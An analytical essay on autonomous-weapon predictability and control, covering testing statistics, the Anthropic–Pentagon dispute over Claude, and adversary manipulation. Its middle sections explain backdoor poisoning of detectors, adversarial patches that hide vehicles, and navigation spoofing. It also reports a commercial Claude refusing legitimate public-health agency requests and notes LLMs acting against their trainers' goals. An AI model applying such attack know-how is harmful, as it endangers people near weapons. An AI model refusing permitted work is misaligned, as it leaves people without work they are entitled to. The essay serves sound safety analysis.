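Suppose a munition must never strike outside a twenty-kilometre box. Engineers can prove that the program blocks any strike when the munition's *estimated* position is outside the box. To prove that it never strikes when its actual position is outside, they must also assume that the estimate is never off by more than, say, 100 metres, and shrink the box by 100 metres on every side. If jamming pushes the error to three kilometres, the proof is still valid, but its assumption no longer holds, and the munition may hit a village outside the box.

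A sensible design therefore uses a small, verified program to constrain a large, unverified neural network. The network proposes a target, and the program blocks the strike if the munition is outside its area, past its time limit or out of permitted attacks. The program can enforce every numerical limit in the commander's order, but it can't check whether the target is a radar, and that identification is the step most likely to go wrong.

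### Updates, learning in the field and swarms

Test results apply only to the version that engineers tested, so the US directive calls for new testing after changes to a weapon's software, to check that its safety features still work. Retraining a network can change its output for images unrelated to the reason for the retraining. An army that sent out an update every two weeks and wanted 30,000 tests without a failure each time would need 780,000 such tests a year.

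Engineers rerun a stored set of tests to catch old errors that have come back. But each time they adjust the software until it passes, those tests become weaker evidence of how it will handle new situations. Testers also need some cases that the developers have never seen.

A weapon that keeps learning in the field changes its own software without anyone approving the new version. If a hundred identical drones each learn from their own flights, they become a hundred slightly different weapons, none of which has been tested. One might learn to treat tractors as harmless after a week over farmland, while another might learn to treat them as threats after a week near a depot. This would make shared faults less common, but it would also make it nearly impossible to say what any single drone will do. The obvious compromise is to let drones collect data, retrain the software at a base, test it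 there and send out one approved version.

Freezing the software also makes a weapon's test results gradually less relevant to the conditions it faces, because the enemy learns about the weapon while it stays the same. In Holland Michel's terms, the weapon keeps its technical predictability but loses operational predictability. An army in a fast-moving drone war has to choose between a weapon tested well for earlier conditions and one barely tested for current conditions, and it is not obvious that the well-tested weapon is always safer for civilians.

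Swarms add the problem that testing one aircraft shows little about a hundred. A hundred drones form 4,950 pairs, any of which might exchange messages. Their behaviour can also change abruptly with numbers. Suppose a drone that wrongly reports a target convinces each neighbour in radio range with a probability of 20%. With four neighbours, it convinces 0.8 others on average, each of those convinces 0.8 more, and the error dies out after reaching about

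$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.8} = 5$$

drones. With eight neighbours the average is 1.6, and the error can spread through the whole swarm. A test with the drones spread out would have found nothing wrong, and then a commander packs them into half the space.

Swarms can be predictable as a group. Users may know that a hundred drones will search 95% of an area within half an hour without knowing which drone will go where. That is enough for a search, but not for an attack, where people near the swarm need to know which objects it will hit. Designers can stop errors from spreading between drones by requiring each drone to confirm a target with its own sensors before attacking, though this gives up some of the speed that made the swarm attractive.

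### Matching the limits to the evidence

Some uncertainty will remain after all this, and an army can limit its use of the weapon accordingly. Suppose the munition has passed 3,000 independent tests, so that failure rates above 1 in 1,000 are unlikely. If the army launches 500 in the conditions it tested, it should expect at most 0.5 wrongful strikes on average. If it launches 50,000, it should allow for 50, so the same evidence could justify the smaller campaign but not the larger one.

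Holland Michel asks what level of predictability is appropriate "in any given instance of use". If 300 tests without a failure are enough for empty sea but not for a town, an army could use the weapon at sea first, record what happens, and widen the permitted conditions as the record grows. The weapon would have to send back data, so launching single-use munitions with no data link would add little evidence.

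### Weapons run by large AI models

Large language models are hard to fit into this scheme. Their makers sell them as general-purpose tools, so there is no short list of conditions to test. The same instruction can produce different answers on different runs. When a model carries out a task on its own, the chance of an error also grows with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete fifty steps without an error about 95% of the time, but at 99% per step, that falls to about 61%.

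Anthropic's model Claude is at the centre of the main public dispute over such weapons. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

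Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons for its restrictions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not object to such weapons in principle and said they might prove critical to national defence, but he said they needed guardrails that do not yet exist. He added that the department had not accepted an offer to work together on reliability. In emails to the department, he said the restrictions came from what Anthropic knew about how its models behave and fail.

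Amodei used "fully autonomous" to mean weapons that take people out of the loop entirely, which is narrower than the department's definition of an autonomous weapon. Much of the argument may have been about weapons that only one side had in mind.

The department did not really dispute the reliability claim in public. According to Security Management, its spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that it did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let any company dictate terms to it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the department had had rules on autonomy for years. According to the court's undisputed account, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said other suppliers had not raised them.

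Michael's best argument was that the acceptable degree of autonomy depends on the risk. In an example SecurityWeek reports, the United States has 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile. A human operator might not be able to tell what to aim at, and an automatic interceptor in space would endanger few people if it erred. The argument is sound as far as it goes and follows the same logic as the limits above. It is unclear whether Anthropic ever disagreed. A defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Amodei's answer to a similar question about a nuclear missile had annoyed the Pentagon, but Michael told Pirate Wires that the company was amenable on missile defence.

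The example shows that a mistake would do little harm, but it doesn't show that the system would work. Michael also suggested that AI might tell warheads from decoys. In that recognition problem, the enemy designs the decoys and there are few real trials. Twenty intercept tests without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 14%. The example also doesn't show that the software should be a large language model, and a narrow program with stated inputs would be much easier to test.

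### What the evidence shows about Anthropic's claim

Amodei's statement gives neither an error rate nor an acceptable threshold, so outsiders cannot check the claim directly. The company has an interest in looking careful, though it also risked an agreement worth up to $200 million. The California court records that LLMs can act against their trainers' goals and that the danger grows when they act with little supervision, which supports caution but does not quantify the risk.

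In 2025, according to the court record, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The incident was small, but it bears on conditions of use. The model was behaving as Anthropic had designed it to for the general public, but the agency's staff had different work to do. Such a refusal is a nuisance in an office, but it could be fatal in an air defence battery.

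A model's record in other military work is weak evidence of whether an autonomous weapon using it would be predictable. Anthropic said that, apart from the dispute over restrictions, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. ARI describes reports that the US military used Claude in the Maven system during the Iran war, where automated targeting helped the military strike many targets quickly. People made the decisions to attack, at least formally, so the results can't show how the model would perform alone. ARI adds that those operations had documented targeting errors, and that it is unclear how well human analysts could check the recommendations.

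Nobody has published anything like 30,000 independent clean tests of a large language model choosing targets in realistic conditions. Until someone does, an army that relied on such a model would be guessing at its failure rate. That alone makes Amodei's conclusion reasonable, but it would not justify a permanent ban, since better tests or better models could change that conclusion.

### The supply chain designation and the courts

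When Anthropic refused the new terms in February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The department then used unpredictability as an argument against Anthropic. In a memo, Michael warned that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be operating a black box controlled by a hostile company.

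Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Undisputed evidence in the case showed that a deployed Claude model is static, and that Anthropic can't see, alter or shut it down on the department's systems. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, and the department and cloud providers test each replacement with prompts that imitate real work before they approve it. The judge noted that the record did not explain why those tests would miss drift or hidden biases.

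This is the freeze-and-retest arrangement described above, and it addresses the concern that a model will change during an operation. It is less effective against hidden biases, because a model could pass every prompt the testers thought of and still behave badly on one they didn't, whether the bias came from a supplier's honest mistake or from sabotage.

On 25 September, unlike the California court, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion, by two votes to one, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts. The law it applied covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, while the law in the California case was about adversaries who might sabotage a system. The majority held that good intentions made no difference. It accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude through training, and answered the point about static models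 by saying that the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber" and would eventually need a new version, which Anthropic would also have trained. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at subversive and deceptive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

Neither court decided whether Claude could run a weapon reliably. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Michael said on television that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The department can buy models from other companies, but it conceded in the California case that Claude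 is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so those models will need the same tests.

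## Capture and manipulation by an adversary

The dispute over Claude was partly about whether a supplier could change military software without the army knowing. An enemy who did that to a weapon would have taken control of it. An enemy can also do this through the command link, the navigation signals, the scene in front of the sensors, the training data, a captured weapon or a person with access. Removing human intervention closes some of these routes but leaves others unguarded.

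### The command link

An adversary who takes over a drone's command link can, at worst, choose its targets. Intercepting its transmissions is easier. By 2009, American forces had discovered that militants in Iraq were watching unencrypted video from US drones, though the militants could not steer them. An operator would probably never notice an eavesdropper but would easily notice a drone turning around contrary to its commands.

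The main defence against a takeover is authentication. The sender attaches to each order a code that only someone with the secret key can compute, and the weapon ignores any order with a wrong code. If the code is 128 bits long, a random guess succeeds about once in $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ attempts. Numbering the orders lets the weapon reject any that an enemy has recorded and replayed. Attackers therefore try to steal the key, find programming errors or break into the operator's computer. There is little public evidence of an attacker steering a military drone through a properly authenticated link, though both sides would have reasons to keep such an attack secret.

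Authentication does not prevent jamming, because an enemy can drown out a signal with noise without having the key. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and described dense Russian jamming along the front. Jamming stops the operator from calling off a strike, though it does not let the enemy command the drone.

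### Navigation signals

Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach a drone, so an enemy can drown them out or imitate them with a transmitter on the ground. The drone can detect that it has lost its position when the signals are drowned out, but imitation, which engineers call spoofing, may make it calculate a wrong position with no sign of trouble. Both methods influence where the weapon goes, and a weapon that picks its own targets may then attack the wrong thing because it is searching the wrong place.

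The most famous case is still disputed. In December 2011, Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American surveillance drone, and said its electronic warfare unit had brought it down. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's link, which made its autopilot take over, and then spoofed its navigation so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. American officials confirmed the loss but blamed a malfunction. Sceptics noted that military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals, and that such aircraft normally also carry inertial navigation, which tracks the aircraft's motion without outside signals.

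The drone's good condition suggests that it did not crash violently, but Iran covered its underside for the display, which might have hidden damage from a rough landing. Neither government has published flight data that would show how the drone came down. Iran certainly has the drone, but nobody has shown publicly that it captured it in flight. Six months later, researchers at the University of Texas spoofed a small civilian helicopter drone and made it dive until a safety pilot took over. Their test showed that spoofing can work against a civilian receiver, which is a much easier target than a military one.

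In March 2026, Ukrainian strike drones came down in all three Baltic states within about 48 hours during attacks on Russian oil ports, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). One hit the chimney of an Estonian power station but injured nobody. Officials and analysts suspected Russian jamming and spoofing. Some of the targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory, so small navigation errors also had time to grow.

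Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia deliberately redirects Ukrainian drones, the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* reports. Military Times found it unclear whether Russia was steering them or only protecting its ports. Either way, the political effects were large. A drone crashed near a Latvian oil storage site in May, and the resulting row led Latvia's prime minister to announce her resignation. Days later, a NATO jet shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia.

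Only a tiny share of the drones Ukraine launches are known to have strayed. UNIAN's *Росія тероризує НАТО українськими дронами*, summarising a report in The Times, says electronic warfare may have sent at least about ten off course since March, without killing anyone. Ukraine sent about 2,500 drones towards targets around the eastern Gulf of Finland in one week of late March, according to Finnish military figures in Forsal's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość*. Ten strays over several months would be 0.4% of that week's launches. The count leaves out any drones that spoofing sent into Russian fields or the sea. At least four more drones entered Baltic airspace on one night in November, according to Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*.

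Nothing in these reports suggests that the drones chose their own targets. A drone that chose its own might have started looking for an oil tank in Estonia. Designers can make this less likely by combining satellite signals with inertial navigation and camera images of the terrain, so that an enemy has to fool all three. Planners can also choose routes where a stray drone would do less harm. Forsal reports that Estonia advised Ukraine to use other corridors.

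### The scene in front of the sensors

Armies have long used decoys. Against image-recognition software, they can also use patterns that mean nothing to a person but change the software's output. In a well-known early example, which ARI recounts, researchers put pieces of tape on a stop sign and the software classified it as a speed limit sign.

Most later experiments tried to hide a vehicle from the software. Hiding a vehicle protects it but does not turn the weapon against anyone. To make a weapon attack a bus, an adversary would have to make the software label the bus as a target, and these experiments show little about how hard that is.

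In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested printed patterns designed to disrupt software that detects vehicles from the air. They put sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of real cars and filmed them from about 40 metres above a street and 60 metres above a car park. The software's confidence scores for the cars fell to between 20% and 34% of normal on the street, and to between 21% and 75% in the car park. Woo and Lee used an older detector and designed the patterns with full knowledge of how it worked. In their computer tests, even a random pattern on the roof cut confidence by 29%, so part of the effect may come from covering the roof with anything.

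In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) got much weaker results. They restricted their patterns to colours that a particular printer could reproduce, and compared each with a control decal of the same size. In simulation, none of their patterns beat the control by more than 2.6 percentage points against any of four object detectors. The patterns did better against a program that labels an image pixel by pixel, but their success rate when seen from nearly overhead fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

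A test with printed decals detected no effect, but it was too small to show that the decals don't work. It could rule out only success rates above 13.3%, and the simulation had predicted 12.1%.

Shrestha and colleagues also found that patterns made for individual pictures fooled the program on all 24 pictures they tried, while a single printable pattern for every vehicle worked on 42% of them. An enemy rarely knows the exact height and angle of a drone's view, so the lower figure is more realistic. Covering the whole vehicle may work better. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% against three families of recognition software, but the test used a camouflaged 1:18 scale model car.

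Defences have improved too. In *ARMOR* (2026), a printed pattern cut an undefended detector's confidence to 0.01, while a detector with special training kept a confidence of 0.75. But when images had motion blur, the specially trained detector did worse than ordinary ones on vehicles without any pattern. Such training might therefore make an army's drones harder to fool but less accurate when they fly fast.

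The experiments suggest that a printed pattern can hide a vehicle, but not reliably, especially from high up. A user without video would notice at most that there were fewer strikes than expected. ARI argues that people must stay in or on the loop because they can recognise attacks that software cannot. This is true of tape on a road sign, which a person would recognise immediately, but a good inflatable tank also fools people.

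### Training data and the supply chain

An enemy who can alter the training data may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the software's behavior only when a particular trigger appears. For example, the software might label any vehicle with a certain painted symbol as a military truck. The enemy could then partly choose what the weapon attacks, and the weapon's users would see no sign of the backdoor beforehand, even in thousands of tests without the trigger.

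Estimates of how much data an enemy must alter vary widely. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO used 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a coloured patch to some of the training pictures and relabelled the objects in them as military trucks. When they altered 20% of the pictures, the attack worked at most 10% of the time. At 40%, it worked up to 52% of the time, but the software's score on clean pictures fell from 94 to about 72 out of 100, a drop its owners would probably notice. The software also often mislabelled clean pictures as trucks, so the wrong labels, rather than the patch, may explain much of the effect.

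*CIS-BA* (2025) found that altering about 0.9% of the training data was enough to plant a trigger in the software while its normal performance stayed stable. The trigger was an arrangement of ordinary objects, a person under an umbrella. *BadDet+* (2026), however, found that altering the data was not enough to make a detector miss objects, and that the attacker also had to interfere with the training process. If that holds for military software, a contractor who trains the model is a greater danger than a stranger who posts doctored pictures online.

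IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a programme on such backdoors from 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to find them. One is to look for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers, which is fast but works poorly on large models. The other is to work backwards to reconstruct the trigger, which was arguably more successful but takes far more computing. Neither method transfers easily from one kind of AI to another, and nobody knows how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model.

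Reese and colleagues also found that models pick up backdoors by accident, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass. An enemy could therefore exploit a trigger that nobody planted. Screening the data can help against deliberate tampering. Given a doctored military picture and a clean one, Liezenga and colleagues' detection method scored the doctored one as more suspicious about 94% of the time.

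An adversary can tamper with a device through its supply chain even if the device contains no AI. In September 2024, Israel detonated explosives it had hidden in thousands of pagers bought by the Lebanese group Hezbollah. Drone buyers face the same problem with cameras, chips and radios. They can inspect samples and use more than one supplier, but few could build every part themselves.

### Captured hardware and insiders

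A drone that lands without exploding gives the enemy a copy of its software, and therefore the detailed knowledge that Woo and Lee assumed their attacker had. The enemy can then test patterns on the software at leisure and use the best one against every identical drone. Chips that erase themselves when opened make this harder. So does encryption, but the Zaporizhzhia drone's recognition code was not encrypted. Giving each weapon its own key stops an enemy from using one captured weapon to command the rest. Because single-use munitions never come back, their owners may not learn that the enemy has one.

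An adversary could also use captured drones to frame the country it took them from. According to UNIAN, Poland and Lithuania have warned that Russia may be collecting Ukrainian drones to stage an attack on a NATO country and blame Ukraine. UNIAN gives no evidence that Russia has such a plan.

An insider needs none of these tricks. An officer with a valid key can send orders that pass every authentication check, and nothing will look wrong until someone asks why she sent them. The usual defence is to divide authority, so that an order needs codes from several people. Suppose each of three officers has a 5% chance of working for the enemy, independently of the others, and any two can issue an order. The chance that at least two are traitors is

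$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%,$$

compared with 5% if one officer could act alone. If each officer is reachable 90% of the time, at least two of them will be available 97% of the time, so the rule need not make the army slower to act. It fails if the officers share a computer that an enemy has broken into, or a commander whom they all obey.

Crewed weapons are also vulnerable to insiders. In 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew his MiG-25 fighter to Japan, and in 2023 the Russian pilot Maksim Kuzminov flew a military helicopter to Ukraine. An autonomous aircraft has no pilot to bribe, but an engineer who corrupts a software update could affect the whole fleet rather than the single aircraft a defecting pilot takes.

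### When a live link is worth the risk

A live link lets people recall a weapon, but it also gives the enemy something to jam or hijack. Suppose users need to recall a weapon on a share $w$ of its missions, the link works on a share $a$ of those occasions, and a recall prevents harm $L$. The enemy hijacks the link on a share $h$ of all missions and causes harm $H$. The link reduces harm overall if

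$$w\,a\,L > h\,H.$$

If users need to recall a weapon on 5% of missions and the link works 40% of those times, the link prevents harm on 2% of missions. If a hijacking does ten times as much harm as a missed recall, because the enemy picks the target, the link is worth having as long as hijackings happen on fewer than 0.2% of missions. Good authentication might well achieve that. Under heavy jamming, the link might work only 2% of the times users need it, and hijackings would then have to happen on fewer than 0.01% of missions.

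An enemy who is spoofing a drone's navigation will probably jam its link as well, so users may be unable to recall the drone when they are most likely to need to. ARI similarly argues that autonomous weapons in general are most useful where the enemy cuts communications, which is also where nobody can call them back.

Designers can avoid part of the dilemma. A weapon could accept only an abort order in flight. Its users could still recall it, but a hijacker could only cancel strikes, not choose new targets. Designers could also make the weapon attack only while it receives a permission signal. This is safer for civilians, but it lets the enemy stop every attack by jamming the signal. An army that sees its drones turn back at the front will want to remove the requirement.

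| What the enemy works through | Effect of less human intervention |
|---|---|
| Command link | The risk falls if the weapon has no link. It hardly changes if the link remains. |
| Navigation signals | The risk rises, because nobody is watching for the wrong coastline. |
| Scene in front of the sensors | The risk rises for tricks a person would see through, but much less for decoys that also fool people. |
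| Training data and supply chain | A backdoor is no likelier, but nobody can refuse the attack it triggers. |
| Captured hardware | The risk rises, because the weapon carries the software that chooses its targets. |
| Insiders | The enemy has fewer people to recruit, but each of them can affect more weapons. |

Less human intervention therefore lowers the risk of capture when the enemy's main strength is breaking into communications, and raises it when the enemy is good at deception or has had time to study the weapon. Armies that rely on predictability to replace live control also face the problem that an enemy who can predict an autonomous system can manipulate it, as Scharre warns in a passage that ARI quotes.

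### Seizing power at home

The adversary might also be a general, a minister or a head of government who turns a country's own weapons on its people. Until now, anyone who tried this has needed many others to obey. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. If a plan requires twenty units and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all twenty obey is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. With automated forces, a leader might need only the consent of the few people who control them.

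The human check is weaker than this calculation suggests. Units watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and plotters rarely need all of them. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership replaced him, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. Soldiers also carry out coups themselves, as in July 2023, when the commander of Niger's presidential guard detained the president he was supposed to protect.

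Nobody has yet seized a country with autonomous weapons, and doing so with today's weapons would be difficult. Drones need people to charge, repair and load them, and those people can refuse to cooperate. Drones also can't do the work of governing, such as collecting taxes or running a ministry. The danger would grow if armies automated maintenance and logistics, or if a short burst of violence were enough to frighten everyone else into obeying.

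A country could build the check into its weapons, for example by having them refuse to operate inside its borders unless several institutions agree. Such a rule could be more dependable than a frightened conscript. But whoever controls the software updates can delete it, so the country would have to divide authority over updates as well. It would also have to divide authority at the highest level. In the United States, at least two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile, which guards against a rogue officer, but the president alone can order the launch.

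### Armed groups

Instead of capturing weapons in flight, armed groups can buy, steal or build them. In its December 2025 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the UN General Assembly expressed concern about autonomous weapons spreading to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". Ordinary drones have already spread to such groups. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures of 5 drone attacks by Mexican cartels in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first six months of 2023.

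Kempkey and colleagues stress that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread from war zones so far. Investigators in Ukraine have looked into claims that people with links to cartels joined the country's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, although the cartels' attacks were already increasing before those reports. Autonomy could matter to such groups because it would replace some of this skill. A group that could buy working target-recognition software would need fewer trained pilots, and if its drones flew without a radio link, police would have no signal to jam or trace.

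A group that wants to terrorise a town could use a less reliable autonomous weapon than a responsible army would accept, because it may not care whom it hits. Engineers need thousands of tests to show that a weapon rarely hits the wrong people, and such a group could skip them. It could also build drones without the limits on area and time that a responsible army sets.

Authentication helps most with stolen military weapons, because a thief without the code can't use them until someone replaces their electronics. Older equipment has no such protection. When the Islamic State took the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014, it captured about 2,300 Humvees, according to Iraq's prime minister, and its fighters could drive them away without a code.

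## Whether a human supervisor can keep control

The case against reducing human intervention depends on supervisors noticing and stopping errors. In the earlier fleet example, the person approving each attack caught 80% of errors, but real supervisors may do much worse. In two of the best-known accidents with computerised air defences, trained crews at the controls shot down friendly or civilian aircraft.

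### What a supervisor needs

The ICRC's list of what a supervisor needs matches three parts of control described earlier: awareness of the situation, enough time, and a mechanism for intervening. Authority belongs on the list too. An operator may have a working stop button but be under orders not to press it without permission from a superior, who may be unavailable. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* uses a similar list and points out that each item needs its own remedy. For example, a clearer screen does not help an operator who cannot recall the missile.

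Time is the easiest of these to calculate. A missile 3 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, arrives in 10 seconds, and in that time the supervisor has to notice it, understand what it is, decide and act. But she doesn't get all 10 seconds. If the ship must destroy the missile at least 1 kilometre away, its interceptor has to get there first, and the radar and computer need time to produce something she can look at. Let $d$ be the distance at detection, $d_{\min}$ the closest acceptable interception, $v$ the missile's speed, $u$ the interceptor's average speed and $t_m$ the time the machine needs. The time left for her is

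$$t_h = \frac{d-d_{\min}}{v} - \frac{d_{\min}}{u} - t_m.$$

If the interceptor averages 600 metres a second and the machine takes 2 seconds, the supervisor has $6.7 - 1.7 - 2 = 3$ seconds. A quick supervisor might need 9 seconds: 1 to notice the missile, 5 to understand it, 2 to decide and 1 to act. The radar would have to detect the missile 4.8 kilometres away to give her that long. If it detected the missile at 15 kilometres, she would have 43 seconds, enough to check a transponder code and ask a colleague.

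When a supervisor has only 3 seconds to respond to a missile, the result depends mostly on what the weapon does if she does nothing. It will let the missile through if it needs her approval to fire, but will shoot if it is set to fire unless she stops it. In such a case, people make the useful decisions earlier, when they choose whether to switch the system to automatic and which parts of the sky it must not fire into.

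### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own. In early April, another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier and killed the pilot, Nathan White. The system had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

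According to MIT Technology Review, the Patriot control station displayed the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. The icons gave crews little basis for doubting those conclusions, and in both cases the crews accepted the computer's classification.

The official explanations of the Tornado's loss differ in emphasis. US Central Command blamed the aircraft's transponder, which answers a coded "friend or foe" query, and found that the Patriot crew had followed its rules and fired in what it believed was self-defence (Aerospace Daily & Defense Report). The British defence ministry also pointed to the failed identification system, but added that the troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado (The Register, 2004). The US Army came closer to the British view, saying in a briefing that Patriot officers had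 trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

The broadest public review came from the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary. It found that the identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Data links between air defence units were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

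Those numbers show the base-rate problem described earlier. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a low rate, about one in 20,500, but friendly aircraft made up 18% of what the Patriots fired at, counting only the nine missiles and the two aircraft.

The board recommended more operator control. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths, so it had reasons to keep much of the automation. More control alone might not have saved the Tornado. An operator who doubted the icon would still have faced a failed transponder, weak links to other units and very little time. The recommendation therefore depends on fixing the identification system and the data links, which the board also requested.

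### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655. All 290 people on board died. The ship had Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced air defence system.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, say that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, replaced this identification with their own wrong judgement. They are right that the crew made the error, but they make the system's output sound clearer than it was. According to the Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the recorded data showed a climbing aircraft that was sending a civilian transponder code, which the crew had to interpret. Some of them reported a descending F-14 fighter instead, partly because an operator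 had associated a military code with the airliner.

The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed. It thought that stress and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit the attack they expected might have played a major role. The captain had just under four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, far longer than the time budget above allows. The display also contributed, because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Someone had to work that out by comparing successive altitude readings during a gunfight.

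The two cases call for nearly opposite corrections, because the Patriot crews trusted a wrong classification while the Vincennes crew overlooked correct data. Telling Navy crews in 1988 to trust their computers less would have made the Vincennes error more likely. Supervisors need to know when to trust the machine, which is much harder to teach than general trust or suspicion.

The Vincennes also counts against the idea that human intervention can only reduce harm. A program that never fired at climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have spared the airliner. (An enemy pilot who learned of that rule could climb, send a civilian code and be equally safe.)

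### Experiments on automation bias

The Patriot crews made the kind of mistake psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military theme, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the participant could change their own. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

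Participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a little more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know just enough about AI to feel that they understand it. Switching wasn't always a mistake, though, because the advice was often right. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would give 50%, so it was reasonable for them to listen to an adviser.

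Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%, counting rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. This description had little effect on the civilians.

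This is encouraging, but the experiment cannot show that military training caused the difference. The cadets knew more about AI than the comparison group, did much better on the practice task (77% correct versus 52%) and answered three years later. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, but the adjustment could not account for whatever leads someone to attend West Point.

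Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably exaggerates their aversion to the advice. If the advice was right in about half the rounds, people would have had to reject good advice nine times in ten. The count seems to include everyone who did not switch answers, and many of those people already had the right one.

People deferred much more in an experiment by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to remember which it had been and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, 135 people in a laboratory reversed their identification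 58.3% of the time, and 423 people online did so 67.3% of the time. Accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, below the 50% expected from guessing.

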